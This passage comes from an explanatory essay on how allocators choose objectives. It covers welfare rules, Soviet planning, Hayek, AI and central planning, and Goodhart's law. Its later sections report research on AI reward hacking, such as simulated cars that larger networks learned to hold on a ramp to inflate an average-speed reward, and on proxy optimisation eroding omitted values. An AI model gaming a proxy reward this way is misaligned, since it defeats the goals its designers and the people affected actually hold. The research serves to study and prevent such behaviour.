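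Shilov and colleagues describe the choice of how far to compare people's welfare as partly a matter of measurement and partly a deliberate decision guided by politics and public sentiment. In their road example, two planners with the same traffic data may still disagree. One says that a minute's delay is the same for everyone, because everyone has 24 hours in a day. The other says that long-distance commuters chose a bigger house over a shorter journey, so their minutes aren't comparable with other people's. Even after the class of rules is settled, its parameters remain open. No axiom explains why γ should be 0.3 and not 0.4. *The Specification Trap* criticizes methods that keep several objectives separate because they only postpone the weighing, and one could say much the same of a rule with open parameters.

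Even so, a published rule whose parameters people can argue about seems better than a partial ranking that stops short of a recommendation, at least for narrow, repeated decisions like these. The agency could also borrow from Wang by computing its plan for a range of parameter values and telling managers when the plan changes. Raising α from 1 to 2 moves about half a coach from the first district to the third, a change managers might well decide is too small to discuss at length.

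### Rights, desert and procedure

The most basic objection is to the welfarism theorem's starting point. Shilov and colleagues write that once the costs are fixed, any other features of the outcomes are irrelevant to the ranking. For example, two plans might each place 12 people in every district. Under the first, the agency draws lots among the applicants, while under the second, the director gives the coaching to friends, who benefit exactly as much. If every individual's cost is the same under both plans, every permissible function C ranks them equally. Many people would say that the second plan is wrong because the applicants had a right to equal consideration, because some of them deserved the help more, or because of how the director made the decision.

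The proof shows that someone who ranks allocations partly by rights must reject either the Pareto principle or continuity. Call the lottery x and the favouritism z, and suppose x is strictly better although each person's costs are the same under both. Then make z very slightly better for everybody. If z still ranks below x, the Pareto principle fails, because a right can outweigh a gain to everyone. If z immediately ranks above x, the Pareto principle holds but continuity fails, and rights only break ties. Believers in rights usually mean the first. That position isn't absurd, but it rejects the axiom that most economists regard as the safest of the three.

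Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, object to reducing fairness to one number. They distinguish equal treatment from equal outcomes and argue that in general one can't have both. The coach example illustrates this, since 2, 2, 2 treats the districts equally and 1, 2, 3 gives them equal results. They add that people who benefit from unequal outcomes tend to argue for equal treatment, and vice versa. They suggest copying the legal system, which mostly sets prohibitions and reacts quickly when something goes wrong, rather than trying to find the best possible state of society.

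An optimiser can handle part of this with constraints. The agency can forbid favouritism outright and apply its rule to the remaining plans. This is probably the best way to handle a right that nobody is willing to trade. It works less well for claims that people do trade, because a constraint holds however large the benefit of breaking it, and a long list of constraints may rule out every plan. The agency also still needs a rule for choosing among the permitted plans, and in the coach example a ban on favouritism leaves all 28.

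Another reply is to count the wrong itself as a harm, so that being passed over for the director's friends is harmful in its own right. This preserves the theorem but weakens it, because if harms can include anything that anybody objects to, the claim that only harms matter rules out little. The designer also has to say how many lost placements one act of favouritism is worth.

Procedure is even harder to include in the ranking. Hall and colleagues acknowledge research showing that people's acceptance of an allocation depends on how the decision was made as well as on who got what. Publishing the assumptions may help with that, but the ranking covers only outcomes, and an agency could follow all four steps without consulting any job seekers.

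Desert and entitlement enter the formulas as unequal weights or exponents. The water rights in the irrigation example work this way, and the result matches what many irrigation districts already do. But the formula takes the rights as given. If a farmer believes that her neighbour's grandfather got his rights by bribing the surveyor, dividing the water in proportion to those rights does not address her objection.

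## What economic planners learned about choosing the objective

Economic planners had to choose an objective long before employment agencies bought software. In a centrally planned economy, a public body decides what each factory makes and where the products go, so it needs a way to tell better plans from worse ones. The Soviet Union tried central planning for decades, while economists argued about whether it could work. Much of the argument was about information and computing power, and new technology keeps reopening it. Economists also argued about whose wants should count and how much, a question that technology has changed very little.

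### Sheets and towels

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective and the constraints are all linear, so that the hundredth unit costs and counts the same as the first. Take a workshop with 120 hours of labour, where a sheet takes 2 hours and a towel takes 1. If it makes s sheets and t towels, the problem is:

maximise a·s + b·t subject to 2s + t ≤ 120, s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0

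Here a is the value of a sheet and b the value of a towel. The permitted plans form a triangle whose corners are making 60 sheets, making 120 towels and making nothing. In a linear problem no plan beats the best corner, so the planner only has to compare 60a with 120b. The best plan is 60 sheets if a sheet is worth more than two towels, and 120 towels if it is worth less. If a sheet is worth exactly two towels, all plans that use all the hours are equally good.

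In the United States, George Dantzig developed his own method for such problems at the Pentagon in 1947. According to Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization* in The Ideas Letter, Dantzig had lost patience with leaders who claimed to have considered all the alternatives but then relied on experience. His algorithm could search the alternatives properly, but someone first had to give it a precise goal.

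The statistician Cosma Shalizi stresses in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that the values a and b have to come from outside the calculation. Kantorovich avoided stating them by letting the planners fix the proportions of the output, which he called the "given assortment", and then looking for the plan that made the most in those proportions. If the workshop must make equal numbers of the two products, a pair takes 3 hours and the answer is 40 of each.

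| What the planner fixes first | Sheets | Towels |
|---|---|---|
| A sheet is worth 3 towels | 60 | 0 |
| A sheet is worth 1½ towels | 0 | 120 |
| Equal numbers of each | 40 | 40 |
| Three towels for every sheet | 24 | 72 |

Shalizi replies, correctly, that this only pushes the problem back a step, because somebody must now choose the proportions. Linear programming also produces shadow prices, which measure how much the score would rise if the planner had a little more of something. If the workshop must make equal numbers of sheets and towels, one more hour yields a third of a pair, and the shadow price is two thirds of a pair for a sheet and one third for a towel. At those prices, 60 sheets, 120 towels and 40 of each are all worth exactly 40 pairs, so the prices can't justify the planner's initial choice of equal numbers.

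Fixing the output and minimising the resources doesn't help either, unless labour is the only resource. Once the workshop also uses cotton, somebody has to decide how many hours of work are worth spending to save a kilo of it.

A planner may not need exact values, though. Suppose each sheet and each towel also takes a kilo of cotton, and the store holds 80 kilos. The plan with 40 of each is now a corner, and it is best whenever a sheet is worth between one and two towels. Someone who values a sheet at 1.2 towels and someone who values it at 1.8 can agree on what to make without settling their disagreement. This helps the planners' case, but each new product adds another value to disagree about, and the Soviet economy had millions of products.

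### Soviet targets

*Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a data scientist's blog post based on the historical novel *Red Plenty* and a 1973 study of Soviet planning, describes how administrators planned for most of Soviet history without explicit values or linear programming. Every year they set a target output for each good, then drew up balance sheets to work out which inputs each factory should receive and what it should produce. They did this by hand into the 1960s. Because the economy had hundreds of thousands of commodities even by their own count, they often planned only the 10,000 most important. When they raised a factory's target, they typically adjusted the plans for its suppliers but not for its suppliers' suppliers. Some factories stood idle for months, waiting for parts that nobody had planned.

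Steel tubes came in thousands of types, but planners often counted them by total weight within a few broad classes. If a thick tube weighs 50 kilos and a thin one 10, a factory can meet a target of 100 tonnes with 2,000 thick tubes or 10,000 thin ones. Thick tubes were easier to make, so factories made too many of them, and thin tubes were always scarce. The planners failed by their own standard, since no official wanted the surplus. Finer categories would have fixed the problem but required far more arithmetic.

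In the late 1960s, a group of economists and computer scientists known as the "optimal planners" pushed for linear programming. In the steel industry, they worked on matching orders from some 60,000 customers for 10,000 types of product to 500 producers. They made modest gains in a few industries. But the values in their objective functions came from older administrators, who had set them on no clear principle, so the planners were finding the exact optimum of an objective that made little sense.

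They also wanted to plan the whole economy, which meant choosing an objective for it. They objected to capitalism partly because traders guess at prices by trial and error, and partly because unequal wealth lets some people obtain far more than others. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, their objective could have spread goods more equally, favoured books over alcohol, and given priority to sectors with slower returns, such as heavy industry. Constraints could have guaranteed full employment. The government never adopted any of these proposals.

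These aims conflict. Favouring books over alcohol means overruling people who would rather have a drink. Building steelworks takes goods from people today for the benefit of people later. A full-employment constraint can keep an inefficient factory open. The optimal planners had trouble with such factories when their model recommended closing some cement works and politicians kept them open. The blog post treats this as political interference, which it may well have been. But an official who kept the works open to protect jobs was pursuing one of the optimal planners' own aims, and nobody could tell the two motives apart using a model that counted only the cost of cement.

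### Weights for twelve billion variables

According to Shalizi, to find an optimal plan for a whole economy, planners would need an objective, complete and accurate knowledge of resources and production methods, and enough computing time.

Getting accurate information was a serious problem in practice, because factory managers lied about how much they could produce in order to get more resources. According to the blog post, Soviet planners preferred the CIA's analyses of some commodities to reports from local Party bosses, even though the CIA thought its own data was very poor.

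On computing, Shalizi gives the best guarantee he knows for solving a linear program. The number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to plan, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. When n and m both grow a thousandfold, the work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planners must treat each product in each place as a separate quantity, and even 1,000 places makes 12 billion quantities. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could solve the 12-million version in one second. The full plan would then take it roughly a thousand years.

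Shalizi himself reckons that faster computers would eventually overcome this objection, since about 35 doublings of computing speed would cancel the factor of 30 billion. The formula is also an upper bound for arbitrary problems. An economy might have some structure that makes its problem easier, but he doubts it, because nearly everything competes for the same labour. Some activities also have fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk uses much the same fuel and crew whether it is full or empty, so a plan can't include half a flight, and problems with such all-or-nothing choices are generally much harder than linear ones.

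Even with an infinitely fast computer and honest managers, somebody would still have to choose the weights, which are the relative values of billions of combinations of product and place. Shalizi points out that a single planner would have to make most of them up. More planners could share the work, but people want different things, and combining their preferences is a social choice problem, with the difficulties that Arrow's theorem describes.

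Shalizi considers letting citizens vote on the plan. Nobody could compare two full plans, so citizens would have to vote on summaries, and officials would fill in the details. He worries that the details depend on values as much as the summary does. If citizens vote for 40 sheets and 40 towels, an official still decides how many of the sheets fit a cot and how many fit a double bed, and large families may have strong views about that. A dictator wouldn't solve the problem, because one person has no real opinion about most of the economy and would also have to leave the details to officials.

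Shalizi admits he has no proof that a good procedure is impossible. He says only that nobody has one, and that without one, internal bargaining and favouritism will determine the decisions. That seems a fair reading of the evidence for a whole economy, but it is too pessimistic for smaller problems. A town can debate three bus plans in full detail, and the agency's managers can look at all 28 ways to place six coaches.

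### Problems that nobody can state first

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a more radical objection in 1973, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They argued that social problems are "wicked", meaning, among other things, that they have no definitive formulation. A city that regards poverty as a lack of income will look at cash payments, while one that regards it as a lack of skills will look at training. Each description points towards a remedy, so planners can't first agree on the problem and then hand it to an optimiser. An agency that counts job placements has likewise taken a view of why unemployment is bad.

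Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, had proposed a way to act without a complete objective, which he called satisficing. Someone who satisfices decides what would be good enough, looks for an option that meets that standard, and stops on finding one. Simon was thinking mainly of the limits of human calculation, but the method also removes the need for some comparisons. Suppose labour is again the workshop's only limit, and the planner asks for at least 30 sheets and 30 towels. Both 45 sheets with 30 towels and 30 sheets with 60 towels meet that standard, so the planner can accept either without deciding how many towels a sheet is worth.

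Satisficing works well when resources are plentiful. But if the planner asks for 50 sheets and 50 towels, the workshop needs 150 hours and has 120, so the planner has to lower a minimum and must again decide how many towels a sheet is worth. A planner who stops at the first acceptable plan might also stop at 30 of each, which leaves 30 hours unused that could have made more towels. Satisficing is a decent reply to people who think a full ranking is necessary, but a poor one to Rittel and Webber, who would ask where the minimum standards came from, since those are value judgements too.

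### Prices as an answer

Shalizi also argues that people will dislike the results of even a plan they all voted for, because they had to guess what they would want and how the plan would turn out. So planners need feedback while the plan is running. Markets provide it by showing what sells and what doesn't, and he knows of no equally rich substitute.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), makes the best-known case for the market as a source of information. Hayek says that if a planner had all the relevant information, "a given system of preferences" and complete knowledge of the available means, finding the best plan would be purely a matter of logic. The workshop is a problem of this sort. Hayek says that society never faces such a problem, because the knowledge exists only in pieces scattered among many people.

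He means particular knowledge that soon goes out of date. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows what is available this week. Such facts can't reach a central office as statistics, because statistics have to lump together items that differ in place and quality. A total for tonnes of steel tube, for example, hides these differences, which may decide what should happen. People on the spot must therefore make the decisions, but they also need some way to take account of the rest of the economy.

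Hayek's answer is prices. If a source of tin runs out, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know which of the two happened. People who make substitutes for tin respond as well, then people who make substitutes for the substitutes, although hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek thinks it remarkable that so many people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he doesn't claim that the adjustment is perfect.

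Hayek's argument covers wants as well as means. He says that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, so he doesn't assume a known system of preferences. But he treats preferences as facts that no planner can collect, which leaves open how to weigh one person's wants against another's.

Markets do weigh them, in a way, because what a person will pay depends on how much money the person has. Suppose a rich household offers the workshop 10 for a spare towel, while a poor household that has no sheets can offer only 3 for one. The towel brings in 10 per hour of work and the sheet 1.5, so the workshop makes the towel. If the poor household had more money, it might offer 25. The sheet would then bring in 12.5 per hour, and the workshop would make it instead, even though neither the households' needs nor the technology had changed. Shalizi calls this "just as much an implicit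 choice of values" as giving the planners an objective function, and at the extreme, people starve because others will pay more for the food.

A defender of markets can accept all of this and still keep Hayek's argument. Shalizi himself blames the combination of markets with gross inequality, and recommends a roughly equal distribution of money alongside market exchange. Hayek wrote in the same year that an extensive system of social services was compatible with competition. Giving the poor household money lets it bid for the sheet, and the workshop can still use the price to decide what to make. Under textbook assumptions, market prices lead to an allocation that allows no Pareto improvement, but each distribution of money leads to a different such allocation, just as the agency had 28 undominated ways to place its coaches. Somebody has to choose the distribution by some means other than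 prices.

### Whether AI revives central planning

The old argument has returned because AI systems can collect and process far more information than a Soviet ministry could. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), suggests that AI may have changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. He also notes that, on Hayek's account, markets discover or even produce new information as well as processing what already exists. Some people in the AI industry side with Hayek. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes a statement by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported in the Wall Street Journal in July, that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting.

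Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, build a model to find out when that matters. It has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and each expects a share of the proceeds that depends on what it could produce with and without the others. If headquarters owns both cafés, coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ when the two work together. If the manager owns the café, that gain is lost, but the manager could still earn a fraction f of the return alone. With the weights in the model, central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

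λ/6 > 1/6 + f/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3f

Headquarters always has the stronger incentive under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. But it applies only if the manager's knowledge can be transferred to headquarters. Otherwise, headquarters gains nothing from owning the cafés, and local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much of this knowledge transferable by learning from sales records, transcripts and sensors.

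They also expect AI to let headquarters handle more at once. With N managers, and a headquarters that can process only K of their businesses, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + f(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés and f = 0.2, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.5 if headquarters can process five cafés, but by only about 1.24 if it can process all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence largely from American retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. These changes fit the theory, but most came before modern AI and could have other causes. They also list reasons to keep decisions local, including rare situations with little data, unusual personal tastes,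 and laws that require a human to decide.

Goldfarb argues in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI could just as well favour decentralization. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is about marketing and supply chains and is held at headquarters, while the local routine is already in a manual. If AI gave a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain, the owner might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model allows for this, though they think coordination will usually favour the centre. Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm.

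The model compares arrangements by joint surplus, the total value produced less the cost of everyone's effort. A café chain can use that measure because its owners want money. Shalizi points out in his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021) that firms are given an objective function, profit, and a whole economy is not. Profit is a claim on goods that other people make, and an economy can't sensibly maximise its claims on itself. The success of Walmart's central planning, which people often cite in this debate, is therefore evidence about knowledge and computing on a large scale, but not evidence that anyone can plan for a country. A public employment agency falls between a firm and a country. It is small enough to compute its best plan but has no profit figure to define "best".

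The legal scholar Przemysław Pałka (2020), in *Algorithmic Central Planning*, does consider planning a whole economy. He answers four practical objections by arguing that phones and connected appliances can gather information about wants and resources, machine learning can supply the allocation algorithm, networks of computers can run it, and drones and self-driving vehicles can carry out the plan. He says he hasn't proved that planning would be more efficient than markets. His answer on computing is weaker than it sounds, because he relies on the growth of computer power and offers nothing like Shalizi's estimate of the number of steps.

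He is more careful about values than many of his critics. He writes that efficiency "is not found in data, but rather assumed by the system". He wants the planner largely to simulate the market and reach the same result with fewer resources. But a faithful simulation would also copy the market's weighting by wealth, so the workshop would still make the rich household's spare towel. To get a different result, somebody has to change the distribution of money or the objective.

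Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that AI could embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans. If he is right, Hayek's objection that planners can't gather the knowledge they need is much weaker, but the system would still need a rule for deciding between conflicting preferences.

Pałka himself worries about freedom. He imagines an algorithm that chooses a person's alarm, clothes, meals, work and dates, and chooses them well. She rates everything, and if she has had too much salmon, she gets beef the next day. The system sometimes lets her choose for herself, but her choices turn out worse, and she eventually stops making them. Pałka thinks many people would accept such a life one convenient step at a time, without ever deciding to give up their freedom. He also fears that the planner would come to shape what people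 want, which would make high ratings poor evidence that the plan was good. Someone who values choosing for its own sake would need to include it in the objective or protect it with a constraint, and ratings of meals don't measure how much it is worth.

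## What happens when a measurable target replaces the goal

Meal ratings, job placements and tonnes of steel tube are all proxy measures. An allocator that pursues a proxy hard enough can serve the underlying goal badly. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this in British monetary policy in 1975. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), he saw statistical regularities collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later worded the idea in the form now known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

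Optimising for a measurable target doesn't always undermine the goal. If an agency starts counting job placements and its coaches find more people jobs, the agency may have got exactly what it wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't show that maximising one will maximise the other, but it doesn't follow that every proxy becomes harmful or that optimising harder always makes things worse. The result depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

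### Searching harder for a high score

Suppose the agency buys training courses and wants the ones that lead to lasting work, but it only has figures for jobs found in the first month. Each course's figure M is its true benefit V plus an error ε:

M = V + ε

When the agency picks the course with the highest M, that course tends to have both a high V and a high ε. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a simple model of this. If the agency picks the best of N courses by the proxy, the expected gain in the proxy score is roughly proportional to √(2 ln N), so searching 10,000 courses instead of 100 raises it by about 41%. A share ρ² of the gain is real, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal, and the rest is error. With a correlation of 0.7, about half is real. Searching more courses widens the gap between score and benefit, but it also increases the benefit, so in this model the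 agency should keep searching.

Other kinds of error do more harm. Suppose one provider in a thousand has typed an extra zero into its figures. An agency that compares ten courses will probably never see that mistake, but one that ranks 10,000 will find about ten such courses at the top of its list, and they will be no better than average. If the extra zeros come from cheats who run poor courses, the agency would do better to pick at random. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression in terms of tails, or how often extreme values occur. Optimisation stays useful while the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

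People also change their behavior to meet targets. Providers who learn that the agency counts first-month jobs can push trainees into any job that lasts a month, and then the old correlation no longer holds.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can do harm even when its numbers are all accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses proxies that omit something people care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people drafting contracts, who also struggle to turn everything they intend into workable terms.

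In the model, one person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. The attributes draw on shared resources, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. A machine receives a proxy that covers only J < L of the attributes and keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the scores on these four attributes, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with a plain chronological feed that scores 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that no score can fall below zero.

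| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early changes benefit everyone concerned, so a short trial of the system would look like a success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute, to explain why later changes do harm. At the start, a little more resource spent on revenue adds seven times as much utility as the same amount spent on diversity. When all four attributes are at 5, the sensitivities are equal, and every further transfer loses more utility than it gains.

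They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Their main theorem is stronger. Under its conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below any level one cares to name. It requires that, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The boundedness condition holds if three things are true:

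- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually falls towards zero.
- Utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- The resource cost of raising an attribute never drops below some fixed positive amount.

The harm from maximising a proxy depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the table, the floor of zero stops utility from falling below 14.14, and a badly run site that began at 2, 2, 2, 2 would gain from maximising the same proxy. An agency that ignores job quality may still be better than no agency. The theorem is more worrying where the omitted attribute can get very bad, as with road deaths.

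One remedy analysed in the paper is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly. But when the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, this remedy achieves nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all the room. It is also hard to build, because the machine has to leave unchanged many attributes that nobody has listed.

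Another remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes them, the person can tell it to raise whichever attributes are currently most sensitive, and utility will rise for a while, provided the machine moves slowly enough for the person to react. The process may stop short of the best state. If the machine takes resources only from diversity, the guarantee ends at about 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 7, with a total of 19.4.

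Combining the two remedies reaches the best state, given further assumptions about the shapes of U and C. At each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine trades one off against the other while holding everything else fixed. Revenue and diversity each move to 5, and then engagement and well-being do the same.

These remedies require less of the person than a complete objective would, since it is easier to say what matters most right now than to write a formula for every possible state. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model only one person and leave combining several people's preferences to later work. An advertiser and a parent looking at the same website would probably name different attributes as most important.

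In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this line of theory to very capable systems with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make such an objective safe. Serious damage takes skill, so a system that acts at random does little harm. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They also grant that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy and badly on the goal, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective. The employment agency has only 28 plans, which a manager can read in full, so its situation is far from the one they fear.

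### The cars that stopped on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable systems exploit bad proxies more. In one simulation, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most of them follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, using the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. The network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The real goal was short commutes without much acceleration, but the reward used average speed in place of commute time.

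Small networks learned to merge the autonomous cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway greatly outnumbered cars on the ramp, but it also made the average commute longer.

Both can happen in an invented example with 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, each with 10 kilometres to go. If the ramp cars merge, the highway cars drive at 80 km/h and the ramp cars at 60, so the average speed is 78 and the average journey takes 7.75 minutes. If the ramp cars stop instead, the highway cars drive at 100 and the average speed rises to 90. But if the ramp cars wait an hour and then also drive at 100, the average journey takes 12 minutes.

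Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed proxies across traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at some model size, so a designer who tested only smaller models would have had little warning.

The on-ramp case is less typical than its fame suggests. Most of the proxies that Pan and colleagues studied correlated positively with the true reward, but average speed on the on-ramp correlated negatively. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found a clear positive correlation in the same kind of simulation. Both results can be right, because the correlation depends on whose driving a study samples. Pan and colleagues sampled networks during training, while Laidlaw and colleagues sampled a model of ordinary human driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely,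 so that sample contains almost no cases in which the proxy fails.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this observation to build a remedy. They penalise the system for ending up in situations that are rare under ordinary behaviour:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J(π, R̃) is the average proxy reward that the system π earns. The μ's are how often the system and the ordinary driver get into each situation and take each action, and χ² measures how far apart these frequencies are. σ is the spread of the proxy reward under ordinary driving, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. No penalty is needed if the correlation is perfect, while a correlation of 0.6 gives the penalty a weight of 0.8σ. The table shows the true reward in three of the paper's simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better.

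| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic, training on the proxy alone gave results about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. The penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour prevented this and achieved 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. It achieved 86% for insulin but only 11% for the epidemic. The epidemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, and a system can't learn how much those matter by staying close to ordinary behaviour.

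Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their method using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues instead train against the worst possible goal among all those with a given correlation to the proxy. This resembles the maximin rule, but the worst case is taken over possible goals rather than people. Their systems did better in the worst case on tests including the traffic simulation. The designer still has to guess the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. One version of their method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway. It lost some of its advantage when they judged it by features missing from that list.

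### Patients ranked by cost

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated that as a measure of how much help the patient needed. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the audit covered 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White, and an industry estimate was that such tools reached about 200 million Americans a year.

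At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $6,000. Even a perfect forecast of cost would give the first person a higher risk score. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an audit of that accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

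*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the algorithm's racial disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues also produced a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as fairer and more accurate. The latter paper repeats the original audit's caution that it examined one algorithm at one medical centre, so its findings may not apply to others.

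Later work has tried to make this kind of mistake easier to catch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a tool called AEquity to re-examine the case, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as targets. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could run a check of that size before buying the software.

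### Better measurement of what?

The audit is good evidence for the view that better measurement would solve the problem. Most people would agree that a programme for patients with complex needs should serve those patients. Cost was a poor measure of need, and illness is a better one. Better measurement would also have helped with the Soviet steel tubes.

But a care programme could sensibly target something other than illness. Suppose three candidates are competing for the last place. The first would run up the largest avoidable hospital bills, the second has the most chronic conditions, and the third would gain the most healthy years from the programme. An insurer might choose the first, someone who prioritises the worst-off would choose the second, and a utilitarian doctor would choose the third. They could disagree even if they all had perfect data. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the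 bias in the original software to this kind of choice, between cutting costs and widening access to care.

Researchers who study bad proxies disagree about which measure is the proxy. In their insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who is short of money, so they treat expected cost as the true goal and a medical measure of risk as the proxy. Their larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall, even after counting the savings on emergency visits at $1,350 each. Laidlaw and colleagues instead treat the patient's health as the true goal and saving money on insulin as the flawed proxy. Giving extra insulin to reduce the risk can therefore count as reward hacking in one paper and as good treatment in the other, and more accurate glucose readings wouldn't settle which is right.

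The on-ramp example raises the same difficulty. If the two stopped cars waited ten minutes instead of an hour, the average journey would fall to 7 minutes, compared with 7.75 when they merge. Holding them back would then be the right policy by average commute time. Designers of real ramp meters sometimes make this argument. The two drivers on the ramp could accept every measurement and still object to a rule that adds up everyone's minutes.

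Fairness also has competing measures. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* lists several, including demographic parity, which requires a system to select the same share of every group, and equalised odds, which requires it to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. If half of one group needs help and a quarter of another does, a test that makes no errors satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, so improving accuracy can't remove the conflict.

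Better measurement can still change some people's minds, because their position rests on a mistake. A hospital manager who chose cost as a convenient stand-in for illness has good reason to drop it after reading the audit, but an insurer who wanted lower bills all along does not.

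## Evidence from road traffic and school transport

Traffic engineers have better data than most allocators. When Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin studied freeways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul for *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* (2005), more than 4,000 detectors in the road were already reporting every 30 seconds. A minute of delay is also easier to measure than illness or the quality of a job. If good measurements were enough to determine which allocation is best, traffic engineers should be able to do it.

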